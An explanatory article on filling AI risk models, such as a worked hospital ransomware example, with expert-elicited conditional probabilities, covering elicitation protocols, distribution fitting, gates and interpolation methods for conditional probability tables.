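# Filling AI risk models with expert-elicited conditional probabilities

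## Risk models and the numbers they need

A quantitative risk model is a set of linked events and quantities from which an analyst calculates how likely a harm is, or how large it will be on average. Nuclear engineers have built such models since the 1970s, and researchers have recently begun building them for harms that AI could cause or worsen, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. A single model can need dozens of probabilities, and for most of them there is no record of past events long enough to estimate from. Modellers therefore use elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities, and their uncertainty, from experts.

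AI companies mostly manage these risks by testing what a system can do and adding safeguards once its scores pass a threshold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a capability is only a source of risk. A test score leaves out who would misuse the system, whom they would attack and what defences they would meet. A risk model is meant to include these factors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers to model their most serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define those methods, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

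### A model with three steps

In an invented example, much smaller than a real model, criminal groups make 50 attempts a year to extort money from a region's hospitals by encrypting their files. To succeed, the attackers must take three steps: break into the hospital's network (A), reach the server that holds the patient files (B), and encrypt the files before anyone stops them (C). Half of all attempts pass the first step. Of those, 40% pass the second, and 20% of the attempts that pass the second also pass the third. Each successful attempt costs the hospital $3 million.

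The chance that one attempt passes all three steps comes from the product rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

With these figures, each attempt has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, chance of success. Fifty attempts a year therefore produce two successes on average, and at $3 million each, the expected annual harm is $6 million. "Expected" means the average over many such years. If the attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, about 13% of years will have no successes (0.96 multiplied by itself 50 times), and other years will have four or five.

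Each factor after the first is a step probability, which is the probability that one step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Experts can easily overlook the word "given", and doing so can cause a large error in the result. Of the 50 attempts, 25 get into the network, 10 reach the server and 2 end in encrypted files. Suppose an expert takes the third question to be about all attempts and answers 2 in 50, or 0.04, when the correct input is 2 in 10, or 0.2. Her belief is right, but the model now returns 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.008. Her misreading of the question lowers the estimate of expected harm from $6 million to $1.2 million.

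Because the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps, doubling any one of them doubles the result. If attackers become twice as likely to encrypt files unnoticed, raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of success per attempt rises to 8%, the hospitals suffer four successful attacks a year, and expected harm reaches $12 million. Doubling the first step's probability from 0.5 would have the same effect, but it would then be at its maximum of 1. The probability of the third step, encryption, could still grow fivefold from 0.2. Better tools could therefore add most to the total at the steps where attackers now fail most often.

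### Nodes, parents and tables

Each event or quantity in a risk model is a node, and the nodes that directly influence it are its parents. In a Bayesian network, arrows run from parents to children without forming loops, and each node has a probability distribution for every combination of its parents' states. The hospital model is a very simple Bayesian network, with its nodes in a single chain.

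In real situations, an event can depend on more than one condition. Suppose that whether the attackers can encrypt the files depends on whether they have reached the server and whether a security team is watching at the time. The node "files encrypted" then has two parents, and the modeller needs a probability for each combination of their states. These probabilities make up the node's conditional probability table.

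| Attackers reach the server | Security team is watching | Probability that they encrypt the files |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 0 |

If the team is watching two-thirds of the time, whether or not attackers are active, the weighted average of the first two rows is 0.2, the same figure as in the simple chain. The simple chain therefore leaves out a fact that would be useful to a hospital manager, that an attack is four times as likely to succeed when the server is unwatched. But each added yes-or-no parent doubles the number of probabilities a node needs, from four with two parents to 32 with five and 1,024 with ten. Jackson and colleagues list this growth among the limits of Bayesian networks, and no expert will answer a thousand questions about one node.

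Nodes also hold different kinds of numbers, including counts (such as the 50 attempts a year), probabilities, and sizes of harm (such as the $3 million). For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues split the count into the number of groups that try and the number of attempts each group makes, because AI could affect the two separately. Making a crime easier attracts new criminals, while automating it lets existing ones work faster. Ten groups making five attempts each give the same total as fifty groups making one each, but the two cases call for different police responses.

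The number of attacks and the harm from each are harder to estimate than probabilities in one respect, because they have no comparable upper limit. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an expert who starts at 0.5 can at most double it. But a single expert who imagines a hundredfold increase in attacks or harm can dominate the panel's average.

### Baseline and uplift

Criminals extorted money from hospitals before they had AI systems to help them, so modellers estimate what AI adds by first setting a baseline, the value of each node when AI gives the actor no meaningful help. They then estimate the same nodes for an actor with an AI system of a stated capability, and call the change from the baseline the uplift.

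In the hospital example, the second column of figures assumes that an AI system writes more convincing emails and better malicious code. The figures in both columns are invented.

| Node | Kind | Baseline | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Count | 50 | 60 |
| Attackers enter the network | Probability | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| They reach the server | Probability | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| They encrypt the files | Probability | 0.2 | 0.3 |
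| Harm per success | Size of harm | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected annual harm | Result | $6 million | about $13 million |

Two nodes each rise by a fifth and one by a half, and together these modest increases more than double the harm (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.16). Testing each capability alone might have shown little cause for concern.

Baselines are the better-documented half of the model. Murray and colleagues build theirs from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and have a specialist review every model. They also tested one reviewer by sending him twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the written reasons. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small and could not show that the other nine values were right.

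The baseline means little for some harms. Murray and colleagues note that the idea applies differently to scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, since these cannot happen without the system. Even for cybercrime, the baseline is getting harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues warn that as attackers build AI into their work in ways outsiders cannot see, it becomes difficult to find attacks that AI did not assist, and that researchers may have to recruit people and measure how they perform with and without it.

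### Why the records are missing

Flood modelers can check their models against flood records, but the worst events in AI risk models have never happened. Their absence so far is only limited evidence about how likely they are. If an event had a 26% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going ten years without it. Ten years without an event therefore cannot rule out even a fairly high annual probability. The calculation also assumes that the probability stays constant, which is a poor assumption for AI. Murray and colleagues regard biological weapons as a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on their probability.

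Many incidents never enter a public record. Companies often keep breaches to themselves, and attackers do not publish their failed attempts. Estimating the probability of a step requires data on failures as well as successes. Two known encryptions, for example, cannot be used to estimate the probability of the third step unless someone also knows that ten attackers reached the server. Public reports may also not mention AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution even where other sources have confirmed it, and damage estimates vary widely between sources.

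AI systems also change faster than records accumulate. If a hospital association collected two years of careful data on AI-assisted attacks, most of the data would end up being about systems that attackers had stopped using. Controlled trials have the same problem, since a trial measures how much one system helps, and a new system soon replaces the one tested.

A lack of records seems to make experts disagree more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questioned 272 experts and found that they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed less about cybercrime, where precedents can partly anchor an estimate, than about areas without historical rates, such as the concentration of power and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The comparison calls for some caution because the risks without historical rates are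 also harder to define, and some experts may have been picturing different events.

### Probabilities as degrees of belief

Elicitation treats a probability as a degree of belief. When there is no record to count from, an expert who answers "0.2" is expressing how strongly she expects the attackers to succeed, given what she knows. She should think their success about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. Probability can also be understood as a long-run frequency, the share of successes in a great many similar trials, but in that sense the number has no clear meaning for an event without similar trials.

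Evidence can count against a degree of belief, so it is more than a feeling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how Bayesian statistics revises such beliefs. The expert's probability is the prior, the belief held before new data arrive, and combining it with the data gives the posterior, the belief held afterwards. If hospitals later record ten attackers on their servers, six of whom encrypt the files, the expert's 0.2 has to rise. The more firmly she held it, the less it rises, which is one reason modellers ask experts for a range as well as a best guess. The questions used to turn a judgement into a full distribution also need careful design.

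Nuclear regulators began using such numbers because they faced a similar shortage. Pumps and valves fail often enough for operators to count the failures, but core meltdowns are rare. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke severe accidents into sequences of smaller failures, assigned each failure a probability, and combined the probabilities. Four years later, a cascade of equipment faults and human errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Touzet and colleagues write that traditional analysis had struggled to predict such a scenario, while the new methods were well suited to modelling it.

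Some links in those sequences had no data behind them. Hora and Iman (1989) describe how a later reactor study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected expert opinion for probabilities that were impossible or too expensive to get from other sources. Because critics had faulted earlier uses of expert opinion, the study followed explicit principles, such as choosing experts with diverse views and using methods that reduce bias. The NRC's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* still calls elicitation an essential part of the agency's probabilistic risk work, used, for example, to estimate human error.

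The precedent shows that a serious regulator can work with elicited probabilities for decades, but not that AI modellers have the right list of steps. A reactor has a known design, and engineers can largely specify in advance how it might fail. Jackson and colleagues stress that this condition does not hold for advanced AI systems, which people use for almost anything in settings that nobody fully controls.

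### The charge of false precision

The main objection to all this is that the numbers look far more exact than they are. The hospital model's estimate of $6 million a year, for example, depends on three step probabilities, all of which would certainly be uncertain. If the first could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the second from 0.2 to 0.6 and the third from 0.1 to 0.4, expected harm would range from $0.9 million to about $25 million a year, even with the number of attempts and the harm per success held fixed. The extremes require all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction, so modellers use propagation, usually thousands of random draws from each node's range, to find how likely the values in between are. But the draws only carry forward the ranges the experts gave, so if the experts were overconfident and their ranges are too narrow, the range for expected harm will be too narrow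 as well.

Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving numbers too much weight because they seem precise. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that more detailed models may make things worse, since each added node needs another poorly grounded estimate. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, certifies vessels on evidence that inspectors can verify. It does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence because nobody can verify them. Submarine engineers do use probabilistic estimates for hazards without a record, such as fires in new lithium-ion batteries. AI risks are much more like these fires than like hull failures, because they too have little track record.

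The modellers reply that explicit numbers make an argument possible. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, hope that publishing their estimates will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Two experts who both call the threat to hospitals "significant" may still disagree about its size. If they fill in the model and one arrives at $6 million and the other at $24 million, they may see from the nodes that they differ only on the third step, where one put 0.2 and the other 0.8. They can then discuss whether security teams notice an attack in time, and perhaps investigate it. Numerical predictions can also be shown to be wrong more easily than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not change, its makers have to look for the mistake.

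The reply has merit, but it defends the numbers as a way to find errors, and the objection was about trusting them.

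## How an expert's judgement becomes a probability distribution

How much to trust an elicited number depends partly on how the modeller obtained it. In the third step of the hospital model, for example, attackers who have reached the server encrypt the files, and this node has the value 0.2. An expert has to supply that number and also show how unsure she is about it.

### Wording the question

A modeller in a hurry might ask, "How likely are hackers to encrypt a hospital's files with AI?" One expert pictures a teenager with a free chatbot and another pictures a professional gang, so their answers will differ even if they agree about everything that matters. A usable question fixes who acts, what access they have to AI, over what period, and which earlier steps have already succeeded:

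*Imagine 100 attempts in 2027 in which a criminal group of about ten people, with paid access to an AI system of the stated capability, has already reached the server holding a hospital's patient files. In how many of these will the group encrypt the files before anyone stops it?*

Specifying the unit, such as one attempt or one year, matters as much as specifying the actor. In the hospital model, ten attempts a year reach the server. If each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds during the year is 89%. An expert who thinks the question is about the whole year will answer 89% when the model needs 20%. Murray and colleagues also tell their estimators that success varies with the attackers' skill and the target's defences, and that they want the average. Without that instruction, an expert may give a wide range because hospitals differ, when the model needs only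 her uncertainty about the average.

An expert can also misread a conditional question by reversing the condition and the outcome. Suppose 30 attacks reach the server, 20 while a security team is watching and 10 while nobody is. With the probabilities from the earlier table, the attackers encrypt the files in 2 of the watched cases and 4 of the unwatched ones. The correct input to the model is the probability of encryption given that nobody is watching, which is 4 in 10. But an investigator whom hospitals call only after an attack has succeeded sees six cases, four of them unwatched. If she answers from experience, she gives 4 in 6, the probability that nobody was watching given that the files were encrypted. Entering 0.67 instead of 0.4 raises the model's expected harm from $6 million to about $8.7 million a year. Experts who rely on incident reports can easily make the same mistake, because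 the reports mostly start from successful attacks.

Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, warns that people who do not know the notation P(B | A) easily confuse it with P(A | B). She also describes a classic experiment on base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is. Participants knew that a man came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and read a description that gave no hint of his profession. Their median estimate of the probability that he was an engineer was 50%, when it should have been 30%.

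Asking for a count out of 100 helps with such errors, because the expert has to picture the whole group before counting part of it. But two cancer specialists who supplied probabilities for a model of a rare tumour often could not imagine 100 patients with the same characteristics, so the modellers described a single patient in words and asked how likely the outcome was. Experts may have the same difficulty with AI-assisted attacks that nobody has yet seen.

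### Private estimates, before and after a discussion

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the procedure that Murray and colleagues adopted for their AI risk models. IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. The experts first study the question and answer it individually. They may consult any source and talk to anyone except the other participants. An analyst then charts all the answers under code names, and a facilitator picks out contrasting ones and asks what could make the true value that high or that low. After the discussion, the experts answer again in private and don't have to move towards the group. The analyst then combines the second answers mathematically, usually by taking a plain average.

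The first private estimate protects the experts from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. For the same reason, the guide advises holding back background data until the discussion. Murray and colleagues instead give their experts historical rates and incident reports at the start. This is understandable, because few people know both AI and a particular crime well enough to make an estimate without such data, but it lets the modellers' own figures influence the answers. Their test with falsified values hints at this. For one step the modellers had changed their best estimate from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer, who saw only the 85%, proposed 60%. That may have been his independent view, but anchoring on the 85% could also have produced an answer between the two figures.

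In a classic Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers, but do not talk. Organisers have often treated convergence as the goal. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) puts more emphasis on agreement. Its experts make private judgements and discuss them, then a facilitator helps them settle on one distribution for the group. This distribution should represent what an impartial observer might believe after hearing the discussion.

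In SHELF, the group agrees on a single distribution and has to give reasons for its shape, so no formula is needed to combine several. But Renooij notes that in groups seeking consensus, one member may dominate or the others may feel pressed to conform. Combining separate answers by formula avoids that pressure, but if the experts never meet, they learn nothing from one another. IDEA lets them exchange arguments and still keeps their final answers separate. Keeping the answers separate also helps AI risk modellers, who want to see where experts disagree, because a single agreed distribution can hide disagreement.

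### Does the discussion help?

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 76 people, divided into eight groups, estimated 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of starfish. The researchers could later check the estimates for 13 of these. Of the 58 participants who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall.

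The groups improved less than their members did. Six of the eight groups became more accurate, but the typical gain was only 4% of the spread between the best and worst individual scores. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. The groups' ranges, which were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, improved a little more. The typical group's ranges contained it for 69% of the questions before the discussion and 77% after, a difference of one question in 13.

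Some of the largest corrections came from people who had misread a question or made a slip. In one group, all but one of the experts expected at most 0.5 starfish in a standard two-minute survey of a reef, but the other expert's answer was so high that it raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, compared with a true figure of 0.14. Catching one such error may improve a risk model more than many small refinements.

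The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from simply reconsidering the answers. The guide cites separate evidence that adding one discussion to a standard Delphi study makes answers more accurate. But the reef scientists were forecasting regularly measured quantities, and nobody has shown that discussion helps as much with events that have never happened.

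### Four answers about one number

In each round, Murray and colleagues ask the expert for four answers about every node, in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, her best guess, and how confident she is, between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies within her range. Asking for the extremes first makes her consider how things could turn out differently before she gives a best guess. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as "between 0 and 1". The minimum confidence is 50% because an expert who is only 40% confident in a range is claiming that the truth probably lies outside it, which people seldom mean.

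For the encryption step, suppose one expert answers 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 80%, and a colleague gives the same three values with 60% confidence. Their ranges look identical, but the colleague is less sure. To compare them, the analyst stretches both to the same confidence level, here 90%. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper values, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level, then:

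new lower value = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper value = B + (U − B) × S/C

The first expert's range becomes 0.0875 to 0.425, and her colleague's becomes 0.05 to 0.5. If a stretched range for a probability goes below 0 or above 1, the analyst cuts it off there. In support of letting experts choose a confidence level that is later converted, the guide cites an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they had to choose one.

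The stretching is crude, and Hemming and colleagues intend it mainly for the charts that experts discuss. The experts can correct a converted range that does not reflect their beliefs, but not if the analyst fits a distribution to it without showing it to them.

The guide drops the fourth answer for one-off events, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a degree of belief. Murray and colleagues keep it for probabilities too. That is defensible for a step probability, which is a success rate over many attempts and so has a true value that may or may not fall within the expert's range.

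### From four answers to a curve

To run the model, the analyst needs a distribution that shows how likely every possible value is. Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to each probability. Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and when both numbers are above 1, the curve peaks at its mode, (α − 1)/(α + β − 2).

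The first expert's best guess was 0.2. If the analyst reads this as the mode, β must equal 4α − 3, which leaves only α to choose. A larger α makes the curve narrower. With α = 3, about 85% of the probability falls within the stretched range of 0.0875 to 0.425. With α = 4, about 91% does, which is close to the 90% the range should contain, so the fitted distribution is Beta(4, 13). This distribution also puts roughly equal probability above and below the range. The expert did not specify that balance, because the four questions do not ask how the probability outside the range is divided.

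Some estimates do not fit any Beta distribution. For one step of a ransomware model, Murray and colleagues' own estimate had a mode of 50% and a range from 20% to 90%. A Beta distribution that peaks at 50% is symmetric, so if its lower end is at 20%, its upper end must be at 80%. The analyst has to move the peak or one of the ends, and should ask the estimator which she would rather change.

The mean of Beta(4, 13) is 4/17, or about 0.235, which is higher than the best guess of 0.2 (the mode) because the curve has a longer tail to the right. When the uncertainties in the factors are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their means, not their modes. With the other inputs held fixed, expected harm is $7.1 million a year using the mean and $6 million using the mode. If three experts all gave these answers, the average of their best guesses would still be 0.2, and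 entering it as an expected value would produce the same error.

If the expert had meant 0.2 as her mean, however, $6 million would be correct. The IDEA protocol does not specify whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a mode, so the estimate of expected harm changes by more than $1 million depending on which one the modeller assumes, and the expert may not know about that assumption. The modeller can avoid this by telling her which one to give before she answers.

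Counts and sizes of harm can exceed 1, so for these Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a Beta curve stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. With its mode at m, its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

If the number of attempts a year has a minimum of 20, a mode of 50 and a maximum of 200, the mean is (20 + 200 + 200)/6 = 70. Using 70 instead of the best guess of 50 raises expected harm from $6 million to $8.4 million. A plain average of the three numbers would be 90, which gives the extremes too much weight. The expert allowed some chance that the true value lies outside her lowest and highest plausible values, so those values should not go into the formula as the minimum (a) and maximum (b). Murray and colleagues instead search for the a and b that make the curve match her range.

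The PERT curve ends at b, so the model treats any larger value as impossible, although the number of attacks has no such limit. The modellers also acknowledge that their three-point estimates describe uncertainty about an average, so the model probably understates the total risk where a few very large events cause most of the harm.

### Coarse bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think it better not to seek a precise probability for rare events without a record. Their assessors instead place each outcome in a likelihood band for a set period, such as one or five years. Each band is ten times as likely as the one below, from 1 in 100 million at the bottom to between 1 in 10 and certainty at the top, with a separate level for what is practically impossible. Familiar examples help assessors choose a band, such as flipping twenty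 heads in a row, which falls between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million. A table combines the likelihood band with one of six levels of severity to give a risk level from 0 to 9.

An expert may well be able to tell a 1-in-100 event from a 1-in-10,000 one even if she could not defend choosing 0.2 over 0.25. But the bands are coarsest in the range the hospital model uses. All three of its step probabilities (0.5, 0.4 and 0.2) fall in the top band, and the third stays there when AI doubles it to 0.4. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year also stays in the top band, rising from 87% at baseline to 99% with the AI system, even though expected harm more than doubles.

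The final table discards even more information. An event in the second severity level, which starts at 20 deaths, receives risk level 5 whether its probability is 2% or 90%. Wisakanto and colleagues' bands can separate an unlikely catastrophe from a likely one, but measuring how much a new AI system adds to an already common crime requires the finer numbers, which take more work to elicit.

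## Filling a conditional probability table from a few answers

A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k probabilities, and the count rises faster when nodes have more states. Suppose the damage from a hospital attack can be minor, serious or severe, and depends on five parents with three states each. The table then has 3^5 = 243 rows, one for each combination of parent states. The three probabilities in each row add up to 1, so an expert has to supply two per row, or 486 in total. Under the IDEA protocol, with four answers per probability in each of two rounds, she would give 3,888 answers for this one node.

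Modellers sometimes reduce the experts' work by giving variables fewer states. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes a model of British bee populations whose parent variables were meant to have more than two states. The modellers cut the number so that their ten experts could finish in time.

Another remedy is to change the network, one of two broad approaches that *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) distinguishes. The modeller can group four of the five parents into two pairs and summarise each pair with a three-state node. The resulting three smaller tables need only 90 numbers in total, but each summary must capture everything about its pair that matters for the damage.

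The other approach keeps the table and uses a rule to fill most of it. Every such rule assumes something about how the parent variables act together. The modeller can't tell from the expert's few answers whether that assumption is wrong without also asking about some of the rows the rule filled.

### Gates

Some events have several possible causes, each sufficient by itself. Attackers might enter a hospital's network by deceiving an employee with an email or by exploiting out-of-date software. Suppose the email works 30% of the time and the software attack 50%. A noisy-OR gate combines such causes, and is "noisy" because a cause that is present can still fail. It usually includes a leak, the probability that the event happens through some cause the model leaves out, such as a stolen laptop:

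P = 1 − (1 − leak) × product of (1 − p_j) over the causes present

With a leak of 0.05, attackers who try both the email and the software attack get in with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.6675. The same three numbers give 0.335 for the email alone, 0.525 for the software attack alone and 0.05 for neither. With ten causes, the expert would supply 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

The modeller has to word the questions carefully, because the p_j exclude the leak. An expert asked how often attackers get in when they use only email will count every entry, including those through the stolen laptop, and answer 33.5%. If the modeller enters the expert's answers for both routes without removing the leak, the gate counts it three times and returns 0.70.

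Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, although they acknowledge that they have not included every path. In this example, that lowers the result for both routes only slightly, to 0.65. But it also gives entry a probability of zero when attackers use neither route, which rules out an AI system finding a route that nobody had listed.

The noisy-OR gate assumes that each cause, when present, succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the hospitals whose staff fall for emails also have old software, a second route adds little, and in the extreme case the probability without the leak is 0.5 instead of 0.65. The gate also cannot represent causes that strengthen each other, such as when a password obtained by email makes the software attack much easier.

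The gate also cannot represent a condition that only makes another cause more likely to produce the effect. In the earlier table, attackers who reach the server encrypt the files with probability 0.1 if a security team is watching and 0.4 if not. An unwatched server never leads to encryption by itself, so its probability as a cause is 0. The gate then returns 0.1 whether or not anyone is watching.

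It is uncertain how often real tables fit the pattern. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study of three existing networks. In two of them, noisy-MAX, which extends noisy-OR to nodes with more than two states, fitted up to half of the tables well. The reduction in parameters can also be modest. In a network for detecting swine fever, noisy-OR gates reduced the parameters from 470 to 348.

An AND gate is for events that need all their parents. The formula that Murray and colleagues print for it multiplies the terms p_j^x_j, where x_j is 1 if parent event j has occurred and 0 if it has not. Any number raised to the power 0 is 1, so if no parent event has occurred, the formula gives a probability of 1. Suppose attackers must both enter the network and install malicious code, with p values of 0.9 and 0.8. The printed formula gives 0.72 when both events have occurred, which is right, but 0.9 when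 only the first has, and certainty when neither has. The correct form is:

P = product of (p_j × x_j) over all the parents

This gives 0.72 when both events have occurred and 0 otherwise. The slip may not have affected the paper's results, because the paper multiplies the step probabilities for a complete path, and the two formulas agree when every x_j is 1.

Murray and colleagues also use a CHOICE gate for routes that exclude one another. Their example is an attacker who can smuggle data out through disguised internet traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but would risk exposure by trying both. The natural formula is an average of the routes' success probabilities, weighted by how often attackers choose each route. If 60% of the hospital attackers choose the email and 40% the software attack, the probability of entry is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38. An OR gate with the same two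 probabilities and no leak gives 0.65, so choosing the wrong gate can cause a larger error than misjudging one of the inputs.

### Interpolating between rows

Gates suit events that either happen or don't. Many nodes instead have ordered states, such as low, medium and high. For these, a modeller can ask experts about a few rows of the table and interpolate the others.

The ranked nodes method places each node's states on a scale from 0 to 1, with "low" covering the bottom third, for example. The expert chooses a rule for combining the parents' positions, usually a weighted average, and supplies the weights and one variance. For each row of the table, the rule gives a point on the child's scale. The modeller centres a bell curve there, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and reads the probability of each state from the area over its part of the scale. Experts usually find the weights and the variance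 by trial and error. Blomaard and colleagues use an automated version in which the expert fills 2(n + 1) rows for n parents, and a computer finds the settings that best reproduce those rows.

In functional interpolation, the expert fills in only the rows where each parent is in its lowest or highest state. With n parents, there are 2^n such rows. The modeller fits a curve to each one and interpolates the curves' parameters to fill in the rows between them. With five three-state parents, the expert fills in 32 rows instead of 243. The method saves no work when every parent has only two states, because the expert must then fill in every row.

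InterBeta needs only two complete rows, one with all the parents in their best states and one with all of them in their worst. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021), in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, suggest asking experts for these rows first, then which parent is most important, and then how important each other parent is relative to it, for example "80% as important".

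In an invented example, a node records what share of a hospital's files the attackers encrypt (under a third, one to two thirds, or over two thirds). Its parents are how much AI help the attackers have (none, some or strong) and whether a security team is watching. For the safest row, with no AI help and a team watching, the expert gives probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%. For the most dangerous row, with strong AI help and no team watching, she gives 1%, 19% and 80%. She thinks the security team matters half as much as the AI help.

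The modeller fits a Beta distribution to each of her two rows, here Beta(1, 4) for the safest and Beta(4, 1) for the most dangerous. Every row then gets a weight W, from 0 for the safest to 1 for the most dangerous. With some AI help (halfway up its scale, so 0.5) and no team watching (1), the weighted average is W = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 = 2/3. The row's own Beta distribution follows from:

α = W × α(dangerous) + (1 − W) × α(safe)

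β = W × β(dangerous) + (1 − W) × β(safe)

This gives α = 3 and β = 2. Finally, the modeller divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds, which contain 11%, 48% and 41% of the probability under Beta(3, 2).

| AI help | Team watching | W | Under a third | One to two thirds | Over two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| None | No | 1/3 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
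| Some | Yes | 1/3 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Some | No | 2/3 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Strong | Yes | 2/3 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Strong | No | 1 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The expert supplied five numbers (two for each extreme row and one weight), and the table needs twelve. But the weights alone make the second and third rows identical, and she may not believe they should be. The absence of a security team adds 1/3 to W in every case. If she thinks a team easily stops attackers without AI help but hardly slows those with strong help, no choice of parent weights can represent that belief.

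More answers loosen the restriction. With a separate weight for each state of a parent, "some" AI help can count for nearly as much as "strong" help. A separate weight for every row can represent interactions, including a parent that reverses the effect of the others. Even then, each row has to be a mixture of the two extreme distributions.

An expert may also know nothing about the extremes, since perhaps no one has yet seen attackers with strong AI help on an unwatched server. Blomaard and colleagues therefore tested a variant called ExtraBeta, in which the expert picks one fairly good and one fairly bad row that she does know, and the computer also extrapolates beyond them. ExtraBeta generally worked better the further apart the two rows were. For tables about household food security, accuracy levelled off once the rows' means differed by about a quarter of the scale, provided the method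 also used weights.

For the three-state node with five three-state parents, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the expert supplies | Numbers | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | All 243 rows | 486 | Nothing is excluded |
| Functional interpolation | 32 extreme rows | 64 | Interactions that appear only at the parents' middle states |
| Ranked nodes, automated | 12 rows | 24 | Interactions outside the chosen averaging rule, and spreads that differ freely from row to row |
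| InterBeta with parent weights | 2 rows and 4 relative weights | 8 | Any parent whose influence on W depends on the others |
| InterBeta with row weights | 2 rows and 241 weights | 245 | Rows off the line between the two extremes |

### Tests against complete tables

Researchers have tested these methods on tables that experts had filled in completely. They usually measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. As a rough guide, if the correct probability is 50%, an estimate of 43% gives an error of 0.01, 35% gives 0.05, and 26% gives 0.13.

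Barons and colleagues tried InterBeta on tables from two groups of experts. In the first group, five experts had each given 48 probabilities for how income, food supply and access to shops affect a household's food security. InterBeta reproduced their tables with average errors between 0.05 and 0.13 using parent weights, and between 0.02 and 0.10 using row weights. For the smaller bee table, which ten experts had filled in, the average errors with parent weights were between 0.001 and 0.047. An average error of 0.13 is considerable, and the error in a single row can be much larger.

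Blomaard and colleagues compared the three interpolation methods on these tables and on others from a model of polar bear survival. They give most detail for the largest table, on sea ice. For that table, InterBeta with only the two extreme rows came closer to the experts' table than ranked nodes or functional interpolation did, and needed fewer answers. Adding parent weights reduced its error by nearly 30% and still required 96% fewer numbers than the full table. Adding weights for the parents' states reduced the error by only about another 8%. Row weights gave the smallest error but required 78 parameters.

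Parent weights mattered most when one parent dominated. In simulated tables where one parent had a correlation of 0.9 with the child and the other two had correlations of 0.1, leaving out the weights made the results clearly worse.

An earlier comparison of five methods for models of human error favoured functional interpolation. According to Blomaard and colleagues, it handled strong influences and uncertainty best but required more from the experts. The other methods were ranked nodes, Cain's method, Røed's method and EBBN. Wisse (2008), in *Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks*, designed EBBN so that the number of judgements grows only in proportion to the number of parents. Cain's method, Røed's method and EBBN had trouble when several factors acted together. The comparison did not include InterBeta, so it does not contradict the newer result, but it suggests that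 the methods requiring the least from experts work poorly when parents interact strongly.

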